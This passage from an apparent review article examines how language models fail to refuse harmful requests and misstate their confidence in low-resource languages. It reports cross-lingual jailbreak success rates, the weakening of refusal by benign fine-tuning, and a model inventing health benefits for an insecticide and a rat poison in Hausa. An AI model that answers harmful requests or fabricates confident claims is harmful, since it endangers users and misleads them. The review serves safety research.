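Several recent tests of factual knowledge don't separate wrong answers from expressions of uncertainty in their main scores. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), which covers Indian languages, grades each answer only as true or false. *SWORD* (2026), which asks models to judge statements in eight languages, counts "Unsure" as incorrect but reports how often it occurs. Two of the models tested averaged fewer than one "Unsure" per 500 statements, so their lower scores in some languages came almost entirely from wrong judgments.

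Afolabi and colleagues also count refusals as wrong, and their prompt asks for the answer alone, which discourages a model from expressing doubt. GPT-5.6 failed to give the correct figure for 78% of the Nigerian questions in Yoruba. The published scores don't separate invented figures, which would be failures of honesty as well as knowledge, from admissions that it didn't know.

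## Evidence from inside models and from training experiments

Counting failures can show that a model refuses fewer harmful requests in Tajik than in English, but not why. The model may not recognize the harm in the Tajik requests, or it may recognize the harm and answer anyway. If it doesn't recognize the harm, it probably needs more Tajik training text. If it does, developers may be able to fix the problem without any safety examples in Tajik. Researchers can look for the cause by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes a request, or by changing its training and checking which languages improve.

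### The internal signal behind refusal

The thousands of numbers that a layer holds for a request can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If harmful requests tend to lie in one region and harmless ones in another, the line from the center of the harmless group to the center of the harmful group defines a direction. Ivanova builds on 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal depends on a single direction of this kind. Roughly, the further a request lies along it, the more likely the model is to refuse.

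In 2025, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and reported that the refusal direction was much the same in every language where the models reliably refused harmful requests. A shared direction could allow English safety training to carry over to other languages. But they found that models often represent harmful and harmless requests close together in languages other than English, so a harmful request may not lie far enough along the direction to trigger a refusal. As Ivanova points out, Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set, and the direction transferred less well to it.

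Ivanova therefore repeated the work on the open model Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table uses the classes of Joshi and colleagues, which run from 0 (almost no data) to 5 (plenty of data).

| Language | Class | Compliance with harmful requests | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
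| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The separation score, which statisticians call the silhouette score, measures how clearly the harmful and harmless requests form two groups. For each request, one calculates

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from other requests of the same kind and $b$ is its average distance from requests of the other kind. The score for a language is the average of $s$ over all requests. It is close to 1 for two tight groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap completely. A request that is 6.4 units from its own kind and 10 from the other kind scores 0.36, about the English average. In Bashkir, the typical distances are more like 9.5 and 10.

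Compliance mostly rises as separation falls, although Tajik has the highest compliance and Bashkir the lowest separation. With only five languages, it is hard to tell whether poor separation causes the compliance or a shortage of training text causes both.

A model with a low score may also still be able to tell the two kinds of request apart. If two crowds are spread along opposite sidewalks of a mile-long street, the average distance between two people is nearly the same whether or not they are on the same side. The score is therefore close to zero, even though the street separates the crowds perfectly. Similarly, harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir could differ clearly in a few of the model's thousands of dimensions and overlap in the rest.

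The refusal direction was also less universal than the 2025 work suggested. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova took the main measurements, but more similar at layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 20 to 25. Bashkir and Tajik may therefore have a refusal signal at a different depth in the model. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, while those from English and Belarusian requests affected refusal in most languages.

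All these results come from one older model. Google's software translated the prompts, and Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi, checked the translations, though those languages help least with Bashkir. WildGuard, an automatic judge, counted the refusals, but its accuracy in Bashkir and Tajik is uncertain. Garbled answers count as compliance, so they may also account for part of the 92% in Tajik.

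### Missing the harm, or recognizing it and answering anyway

Researchers can test whether a model fails to recognize harmful requests or recognizes them but answers anyway. They train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests in English, then test it on Swahili. If the classifier sorts the Swahili requests correctly but the model still answers the harmful ones, the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't recognize the harm, though it might represent harm differently in the two languages.

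Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, ran a test like this on the Qwen2.5 models, with a classifier trained on English, Chinese and Korean. Its accuracy in Swahili was higher for models that did better on a general knowledge test in Swahili, with smaller gains among the strongest models. A model with a reasonable grasp of Swahili thus represents harm in a way that a classifier trained on other languages can read. (The fitted curve matches the data almost perfectly, but it has three adjustable constants and covers one family of models, so its exact shape is uncertain.)

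An experiment by Ivanova also suggests that a model can refuse requests in low-resource languages if its internal refusal signal is strong enough. Strengthening the model's English refusal signal lowered compliance from 92% to 43% in Tajik, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. But this intervention pushes the model toward refusing any request, harmful or not, so the result doesn't show that the model can distinguish harmful Tajik requests from harmless ones.

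In some cases, models also clearly fail to recognize harm. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A parent asked in Swahili how much to charge men for sex with an 18-year-old daughter. In its reasoning, which was in English, the model interpreted this as a question about money for the daughter's wedding. Being more willing to refuse harmful requests would not have helped, because the model had interpreted this one as harmless.

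Both failures therefore occur, and which one is more common probably depends on how well the model knows the language.

### Why partial understanding may be the riskiest

A model with almost no Swahili rarely refuses a harmful request in Swahili, but it also rarely gives a useful answer. A model with excellent Swahili can give useful answers but will usually recognize the harm and refuse. The greatest danger may lie between the two, as in this invented example:

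| Grasp of the language | Fails to refuse | Able to write a usable answer | Usable harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Partial | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Good | 5% | 95% | 5% |

The last column multiplies the previous two, which assumes they are independent. The pattern appears only if a model learns to write useful answers in a language before it learns to recognize harm in that language. If the two abilities improved together, or recognition came first, the middle row would be much less alarming.

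None of the studies in this section directly tests this inference. Testing it would require counting usable harmful answers in one language across models of increasing skill. If the inference is right, a developer who improves a model's Swahili without checking its refusals could make the model more dangerous for a time, even though its compliance rate falls.

### Where ordinary safety training stops working

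Qin and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training on Qwen3-8B. They trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested with 315 harmful prompts in each of those languages and six others. The table shows the attack success rate in six of the ten languages. "Ordinary training" means supervised fine-tuning on safe example answers.

| Language | In the training data | Before | After ordinary training | After self-distillation |
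|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 13.7% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2% | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| Korean | No | 13.3% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Thai | No | 9.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Javanese | No | 19.7% | 35.9% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | No | 94.9% | 96.2% | 63.8% |

Ordinary training lowered the rate in eight of the ten languages but raised it slightly in Swahili and considerably in Javanese. Six preference-training methods did no better in Swahili, leaving the rate between 94% and 96%.

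The model's weak Swahili is a more likely cause of this result than the absence of Swahili from the training data, because Thai and Korean were absent too. Before any safety training, Qwen3-8B solved 75% of a set of school math problems in Thai but only 31% of the same ones in Swahili. Lemofouet and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from *The Language Barrier*, which found that safety training mainly helps in languages that are well represented in pre-training.

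Qin and colleagues count both unusable and harmful answers as successful attacks, unlike the studies that count only harmful ones, so the 95% is not the rate of dangerous answers. They don't report the two separately for the untreated model or for ordinary training, so some of the failures in Swahili may be due to a lack of skill.

The outcome also depends on the model. With Llama 3 8B, ordinary training lowered the rate of harmful answers from 69.5% to 50.8% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 6.4% in Javanese. But the training was hardly a success, because the model's average score on a multilingual knowledge test also fell, from 48% to 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

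### What self-distillation changes

Ordinary safety training needs an example answer for every request, and good ones are hard to get in languages like Bengali. Self-distillation avoids this by using a model's behavior in English to train the same model in other languages. It works as follows:

- Take a harmful request in English and its translation into Bengali.
- Give one copy of the model, the teacher, both versions, and tell it to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
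- Give another copy, the student, only the Bengali version.
- At each word of the answer, compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to every possible next word, and adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The Qwen3-8B teacher stays fixed throughout. Its attack success rate averaged 5.7% over the ten languages when it had the English version, compared with 21.7% without that version.

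The method gives most weight to words where the teacher's confidence score is high and the student gives the teacher's preferred word a low probability. For example, if the confidence score is 0.9 and the student's probability is 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the student's probability were 0.95, the weight would be only 0.045. The method then rescales the weights within each answer. Words that express a refusal tend to get higher weights than filler, so training concentrates on the decision to refuse.

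The version of self-distillation that trains on answers written by the student cut Llama 3 8B's attack success rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1%, although none of the training requests were in Swahili. The model's score on the knowledge test stayed at 48%, so it had not become safer by losing the ability to answer questions.

When Qwen3-8B was trained on answers written by the teacher, its rate of unsafe or unusable answers in Swahili fell only to 63.8%, but unusable answers made up 57.1 points of that and unsafe ones only 6.7. After training, the model's English reasoning about the parent's request correctly identified the harm, but its Swahili reply was incoherent. Refusal had transferred to the model's reasoning, but the model lacked the Swahili to express it. This is much better than a harmful answer, though the user still doesn't get a clear refusal.

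Qin and colleagues also varied the teacher's input, which gives a clue about whether models recognize harm without a translation. The table shows the average attack success rate across the ten languages after training with each kind of teacher.

| What the teacher received besides the original request | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No self-distillation | 21.7% | 21.2% |
| English translation only | 15.6% | 7.0% |
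| Instruction to reason in English only | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.0% | 2.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, the instruction to reason in English provided most of the benefit, even without a translation. The teacher must often have been able to recognize the harm in the foreign text, which suggests that the untreated model could detect more harm than its answers indicated. But these averages include English and other well-resourced languages, so they don't show how often this was true in Swahili.

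Self-distillation can only pass on safety that the model already has, so a model that refuses poorly in English would make a poor teacher. A bad translation could also lead the teacher to respond to a different request from the one the student sees.

### What aligning meaning across languages changes

Yang and colleagues describe a three-step method, language-agnostic semantic alignment (LASA), that connects refusal to the part of the model where languages overlap most.

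The first step is to find the right layer. The researchers give the model the same requests in several languages and calculate the separation score at each layer twice, once with the requests grouped by language and once with all translations of the same request grouped together. They choose the layer where grouping by meaning has the greatest advantage over grouping by language. In the seven models they examined, this layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through the model. In Qwen2.5-14B it was layer 29, next to the layer where Ivanova found little separation in Bashkir and Tajik. Those low scores therefore probably don't come from measuring too close to the model's output.

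The researchers next train a small classifier, less than 0.2% of the model's size, to label requests as harmful or harmless based on that layer's activity. Finally, they train the model to answer with the classifier's output as an extra input, so it learns to refuse when the classifier labels a request harmful. All the safety training is in English, Chinese and Korean.

The table shows attack success rates on the prompt set that Qin and colleagues used. The middle column gives the range over six other training methods.

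| Model and language | Before | Other methods | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 56% | 44–57% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 27% | 11–19% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 46% | 19–38% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 39% | 9–17% | 5% |

This is the strongest evidence that models detect some harm in Swahili that they don't act on. Neither the classifier nor the model received any Swahili safety examples, so the improvement must come from information about harm already in the model's middle layers. The classifier worked less well on Llama's last layer, where the average attack success rate was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the layer Yang and colleagues chose and 4.4% for the best other method. This fits the earlier finding that middle layers also give better confidence estimates outside English.

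LASA is less effective when the harm is harder to see. On a second set of prompts, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili was still 25%, down from 86%. Yang and colleagues also tested prompts written partly in emoji. LASA lowered the rate to 3% when the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, but only to 11% when a reader had to work out the meaning in several steps. A model with weak Swahili may have similar trouble with ordinary Swahili sentences. The tests also left out ambiguous requests, which a more cautious model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

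Results can be compared within each of the two studies, but not between them. For the same untreated model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same Swahili prompts, Yang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 56% and Qin and colleagues report 99%. This gap, which may come from how they graded unusable answers, is larger than most of the differences between training methods.

Lemofouet and colleagues report that Shin and Hwang identified the layers most important for safety in a model that refuses harmful requests well in a high-resource language, then moved those layers into a model specialized in a low-resource language. The second model became safer without further training and kept its scores on general tests. This is more evidence that safety learned in one language can transfer to another, at least when the two models have the same design.

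### Instruction tuning makes models more confident

Training can also carry unwanted behavior from one language to another. Huang and colleagues trained three small models on instruction data mostly from high-resource languages, then tested them on the same multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. The table shows averages across all 42 for OpenHermes, one of the training datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ECE, before | ECE, after | ECE, after training with label smoothing |
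|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |

Accuracy rose by one to five points, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose for all three models, more than sixfold for Gemma. As the Yoruba results described earlier showed, a push toward confident answers can transfer to a language without the knowledge that would justify the confidence. The one exception was Mistral on a second test with up to ten options per question, where its ECE fell slightly after training, from 15.0% to 13.2%.

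Label smoothing changes the target that the model learns to match. Ordinary training rewards the model for giving the next word of an example answer a probability of 1 and every other word a probability of 0. With smoothing at a rate $\beta$ and $K$ possible words, the target for each word becomes

$$\text{new target} = (1-\beta) \times \text{old target} + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

If there were only four possible words and $\beta$ were 0.1, the target would be 0.925 for the right word and 0.025 for each of the others. Training then no longer pushes the model toward complete certainty. In the experiments, smoothing reduced ECE in every combination of model, dataset and test, with almost no loss of accuracy. Smoothing required no data in low-resource languages.

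Smoothing may have helped only by lowering average confidence, since these models were right less than half the time and being less sure of every answer would reduce their ECE. Huang and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether smoothing also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The result also concerns the probabilities that small models assign to answer options, so it is weak evidence about whether a large chatbot would write "I'm not sure" more often in Yoruba.

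### A confidence estimator trained on French

If different languages share an internal signal of doubt, an estimator trained to read it in one language should work in others. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tested this in *Shared Doubt* with a simple estimator that uses a weighted average of a model's layers to predict whether the model's answer is right. They trained it only on French questions and answers, then used it in five other languages without adjustment. The table gives its AUROC for Qwen3-8B on one of two question sets, along with that of an estimator trained on each language. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

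| Language | Trained on French | Trained on the language itself |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82% | 82% |
| Spanish | 82% | 83% |
| Russian | 80% | 79% |
| Polish | 73% | 82% |
| English | 70% | 78% |
| Japanese | 64% | 87% |

The French estimator was better than chance in every language, so the languages share part of the signal. It lost nothing or almost nothing in Spanish and Russian, but most of its value in Japanese. On the other set of questions, its AUROC was between 72% and 75% in all five languages, compared with 78% in French. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that the estimator gets worse the less similar a language is to French. That fits the Spanish and Japanese results, but doesn't explain why the estimator did better in Russian than in English.

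The level of confidence transferred less predictably. On the second set of questions, the estimator's ECE was 16% in French and 42% in Russian. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that calibration suffers when the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. But accuracy was 27% in French and 22% in Russian, a difference too small to explain the whole increase in ECE. Anyone who used the estimator in a new language would need some questions with known answers to check and rescale it.

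None of the five languages is low-resource, and Kyriakou and colleagues expect worse results in languages with less training data. The Japanese result shows how large the loss could be. On the first set of questions in Japanese, the French estimator had an AUROC of 64%, compared with 81% for the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to its own answer. A developer without labeled data in Yoruba might therefore do better with this simpler measure, at least for ranking answers.

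The study also doesn't test specialist fields. The estimator relied most on the model's middle layers, where different languages have similar representations, but a signal that works across languages may not work across subjects. A detector trained on general-knowledge questions in French could work on the same questions in Spanish and still miss invented case law in both languages.

### Harmless training on a new language can weaken refusal

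Many communities adapt open models to their own language by training them on ordinary text. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues report that Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that training a safety-trained model on a new or invented language can weaken its refusals, even if all the new data are harmless. The review gives no figures, so it is unclear how large or common the effect is.

One plausible cause is that new training shifts the internal representations that refusal depends on. If a model refuses when a request's representation lies far enough along a certain direction, then shifting these representations could stop it from refusing some harmful requests, even if it learned nothing harmful.

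Training on safety data can also make a model easier to attack. Ordinary safety training nearly doubled the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B in Javanese, as described above. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe an attempt to teach open models to refuse by having them imitate OpenAI's o1-mini. When the training data included ambiguous refusals, the success rate of attacks rose by as much as 16.6 percentage points, and filtering out those examples made the increase smaller. A team that adapts a model to Hausa would therefore need to retest refusal in both English and Hausa.

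### Restoring refusal in models for rare programming languages

The same question arises when a company trains a model on its own programming language. Giagnorio and colleagues did this with Gleam and MoonBit. Further pre-training improved coding most, but applying it to a model that already follows instructions can damage that ability. They therefore began with the base model, which has had no post-training, and trained it on code in the new language. They then added the difference between the original developer's instruction-following model and its base model:

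$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{Gleam}} + (W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Each $W$ stands for all the numbers, or weights, that make up a model. If one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruction-following model and 0.46 after training on Gleam, its new value is 0.46 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.49. The method restored instruction-following without repeating post-training, and raised coding success further.

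The weight difference includes everything that post-training changed, so it should contain whatever the original model learned about refusing and expressing doubt. Adding it might therefore restore refusal along with instruction-following. But the difference comes from a model that had not been trained on Gleam. If the Gleam training moved the model's internal representation of harm, the added weights might no longer connect that representation to refusal, and the model could follow instructions well while refusing less.

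Instruction tuning can also make models overconfident, which is a problem for honesty. If the original post-training did this, adding the difference would probably transfer the overconfidence too. The resulting model could write better Gleam than before and sound as sure of it as of its Python, even though most of its Gleam programs still fail the hardest tests.

Giagnorio and colleagues focus on whether the new models write working programs, which doesn't settle either question. Neither do the studies of Swahili and Yoruba, since they test human languages and none adds a weight difference of this kind. A direct test would give the original and specialized models the same harmful requests for programs in Python and Gleam, along with similar harmless ones, and compare their refusals. It would also compare each model's confidence with how often its programs pass their tests.

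## Real conversations and users' reliance on answers

Tests with fixed questions measure how often a model is wrong and how confident it is, but not what people ask for in each language or whether readers believe the answers. Experiments with readers and records of real conversations provide some of this information, though mostly for languages with plenty of data.

### How Claude's answers vary by language

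Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analyzes 309,815 claude.ai conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer. The conversations come from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) and language, covering the site's 20 most common languages.

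A "value" here is a consideration that an answer states or demonstrates, such as accuracy or encouragement. The term doesn't imply that the model holds beliefs of its own. The method has three steps:

- Start from the 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, found in earlier conversations with Claude, and group them by hand into 339.
- Have Claude mark each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation, and record the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.
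- Work out statistically which values tend to appear together, and use the strongest patterns as axes.

This produced four axes. The table shows the languages in which Claude leaned furthest each way.

| Axis | Leaned furthest one way | Leaned furthest the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Warmth or rigor | Warmth: Hindi, Arabic | Rigor: English, Russian |
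| Depth or brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Candor: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |

Claude's behavior differed most between languages in warmth versus rigor and in candor versus execution. Warmth meant polite language, humor and praise for a person's ideas, while rigor meant challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Claude admitted its errors more often in Dutch and focused more on completing the task in Indonesian.

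The candor axis is the closest to honesty about uncertainty, but it doesn't measure calibration, because nobody checked whether Claude's answers were right. Claude can only admit errors it has made, so the Dutch result could mean that it made more mistakes in Dutch, that Dutch speakers pointed out more of them, or that it admitted a larger share. A lean toward execution in Indonesian doesn't necessarily mean less candor, since The Decoder notes that both could appear in the same conversation.

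Anthropic charts the differences between languages, but its text gives figures only for the differences between models. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations toward deference and 0.17 toward warmth, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 toward caution. The two models are therefore 0.38 standard deviations apart on the deference-caution axis. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. Anthropic calls the model differences small relative to the variation between conversations. The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation that remains after Anthropic's statistical controls.

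### Separating language from topic

People use Claude for different things in different languages, which could make Claude seem to treat the languages differently when it doesn't. Suppose that in both Hindi and Russian, Claude's answers are warm in 80% of conversations about personal problems and 30% of those about business. If personal problems make up 60% of the Hindi conversations and 20% of the Russian ones, and the rest are about business, Claude will be warm in 60% of Hindi conversations and 40% of Russian ones.

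Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values, which should remove most differences of this kind. But a topic such as "career advice" can cover quite different questions in two countries, and Anthropic lists age, profession and region as possible influences it has not yet studied. The controls might also remove some of the effect of language. If Claude's warm first reply in Hindi leads the user to write more warmly, adjusting for the user's values hides some of Claude's own warmth.

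The labels are another weak point because Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned them and might mistake routine politeness in Hindi for warmth. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but according to The Decoder, the company doesn't rule out some remaining bias. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026) analyzed 89,253 outputs from 12 other models in English, French and Chinese. The original language of an output became much harder to identify after translation, and harder still when names were hidden, so names and wording can be mistaken for cultural differences.

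Experiments can rule out differences in topic as an explanation by fixing the topics in advance. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models write about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, Wang trained a simple classifier to separate passages for and against, then measured where the neutral passages fell between them. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. However, the measure concerns political balance, and it depends on the passages for and against as well as the neutral ones. If a model argued in favor more mildly in one language than in another, its neutral passages could appear to shift even if they were the same.

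In a smaller test, a writer for the magazine The Argument paid people to translate survey questions and requests for advice into five languages, then put each question to three chatbots three times per language. Some answers differed, but the writer concluded that language probably doesn't change how models think. Both results could be right if the shifts are small, because three answers to a question reveal only large changes. Detecting an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 conversations in each language.

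None of this evidence covers the lowest-resource languages. Of the languages Anthropic names, the one with the fewest resources is probably Indonesian, which Joshi and colleagues put in class 3.

### How often confident wording is wrong

Whether an answer misleads someone depends on its wording as well as its accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied wording and accuracy in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and prompted the models to add a phrase such as "it might be" or "it must be".

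For GPT-4o, three people per language rated how certain each phrase sounded, from 1 to 7. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong, and the majority decided each phrase's category. The raters' agreement was only fair to moderate, ranging from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin, with the other three languages in between. Lower overall accuracy in Mandarin accounts for a little under half of this gap. GPT-4o got 19% of all the questions wrong in English and 24% in Mandarin. If strong wording had been as good a sign of a correct answer in Mandarin as in English, about 14% of the strongly worded Mandarin answers would have been wrong.

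Among answers that included a confidence phrase, GPT-4o also used strong wording in 80% of those in Mandarin, compared with 42% of those in English. About 14% of these answers in Mandarin were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about 5% in English. Rathi and colleagues point out that Mandarin and German speakers also tend to use more emphatic wording than English speakers, so the model may have been following how people speak each language.

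Excluded answers seriously weaken these comparisons. GPT-4o added a confidence phrase as instructed in only 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin ones, compared with 89% in French. The analysis leaves out answers without one, so the English and Mandarin figures may come from questions of different difficulty. The prompts also included worked examples with confident and hesitant phrases in random order, so the examples didn't show the models that their wording should match their uncertainty.

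### How much readers rely on it

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". For each question, they chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later. The researchers left Mandarin out of this experiment because the models produced too few hedges in it.

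The last column multiplies the previous two to give the chance that a strongly worded answer from GPT-4o is wrong and the reader relies on it anyway.

| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Reliance on strong wording | Wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |
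| Mandarin | 18% | Not tested | – |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong slightly more often in French than in Japanese, but the risk was higher in Japanese because readers relied on them much more. For the smaller Llama model, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that readers are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That was true in the experiment, where they never saw the answer itself, but real readers catch some errors. The participants also had nothing to lose by trusting the AI, and bilingual people recruited online may not behave like people who speak only Japanese.

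Hedging gave less protection in Japanese too. People relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, even though 59% of GPT-4o's confidence phrases in Japanese were weak, the highest share of the five languages. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them.

Outside experiments, models rarely express confidence in words unless asked. Readers tended to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Preference training may partly explain the lack of hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the people who compare answers for such training are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. The paper tested only English phrases with readers from the United States, and warned that people from other cultures might respond differently.

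### Why equal error rates can carry unequal risk

The share of answers that mislead a reader depends on three things: how often the model uses each kind of wording, how often answers with that wording are wrong, and how often readers rely on it. Adding up over the kinds of wording $w$ gives

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{w} P(w) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid w) \times P(\text{rely} \mid w)$$

In the following invented example, a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong in each of two languages. As before, readers can't tell which answers are wrong.

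| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with strong wording | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 10 | 16 |
| Reliance on strong wording | 65% | 80% |
| Reliance on hedged wording | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong answers that readers rely on | 8.5 | 11.2 |

The model makes the same number of errors in both languages and hedges more of them in B, but its errors still mislead readers more often in B. A developer who measured only accuracy would see no difference between the languages, and one who also measured hedging would wrongly conclude that B was safer.

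Anthropic's records show that the tone of Claude's answers varies with language, but they don't show how often the answers are wrong or what readers do with them. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Whether the Hindi speaker would be misled depends on how people usually read friendly feedback in Hindi, which the study didn't measure. In laboratory tests, models' confidence fell less than their accuracy outside English. Nobody has yet measured error, wording and reliance together in a low-resource language.

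### Unsafe product advice in Hausa

The unsafe product advice in Hausa mentioned earlier shows how these factors can combine in a language with more than 100 million speakers. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked the model in Hausa about the health benefits of fiya-fiya, an insecticide, and shinkafar bera, a rat poison. The model described the insecticide as a nutritious leaf and the poison as an edible locust. It also gave the first half of May as the time to plant spaghetti.

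The model apparently didn't recognize the product names and guessed. Inuwa-Dutse says "I don't know" would have been enough for one of the answers. The paper attributes the guessing to the model putting fluent Hausa ahead of safety and truth, but the examples don't test this. The questions also assumed that the products were good for people, which could mislead a model in any language, and the paper includes no English versions for comparison.

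The evidence consists of a handful of selected examples from one researcher using one model, with no count of how many prompts it took to find them. It shows that such answers occur but not how often. In a survey of 61 people, 98% identified the products as toxic and the rest didn't know them. Most local readers would therefore probably spot these errors, but similar advice about a less familiar product could be more dangerous.

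Automatic grading could miss the same mistake. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a later case study of Hausa, uses a language model to label answers as safe or unsafe. The model's instructions mention local concerns such as misinformation about traditional medicine, but a grader that also mistook fiya-fiya for a leaf might still label the advice safe.

### Programmers who use niche languages

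There appears to be no comparable field evidence from people who program in languages such as Racket or Gleam. Anthropic's study compares human languages and includes only subjective tasks, which excludes most requests for code. The closest records concern package names that models invented and someone later registered, but they cover Python and JavaScript and don't show whether any programmer installed the packages because a model suggested them.

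Findings about how people rely on answers to trivia questions may not apply to programmers, who can run code before trusting it. Racket programmers might also expect a model to be bad at Racket and check its code more carefully than Python programmers do. A higher error rate in Racket would do less harm than the rate alone suggests if they do check more carefully, and more if they instead trust the model as much as they learned to with Python.

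## How to test coverage across languages and fields

Learning how a model behaves in a rarely used language or field requires testing it there, in a way that separates failures of honesty or refusal from failures of skill. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a large attempt to do this for harmful requests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

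### The ten-language government exercise

The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts in five harm categories: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its instructions), 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts, partly with software, and native speakers checked them. Singapore ran the models. A third model and human graders judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

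Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. The published results don't show which model had which rate. In every language, both models' rates were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English rates. Rates were slightly lower than in English for most languages, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin.

The gaps were much larger in some categories. Jailbreaks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. A single rate for each language would hide both results.

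The Korean study also compared Korean and English prompt by prompt. In 127 cases, a jailbreak worked in one language but not the other because the model gave a different answer. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. If the language made no difference, the cases would split about evenly, and this split is far too uneven to be chance. This comparison relies on parallel prompts, and it needs fewer prompts than comparing two separate samples because both languages are tested on the same easy and hard prompts.

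The results date from early 2025 and mostly come from a single run per language, so they are weak evidence about current models. The problems the graders ran into are more useful for planning a new test.

### Where model judges and people disagreed

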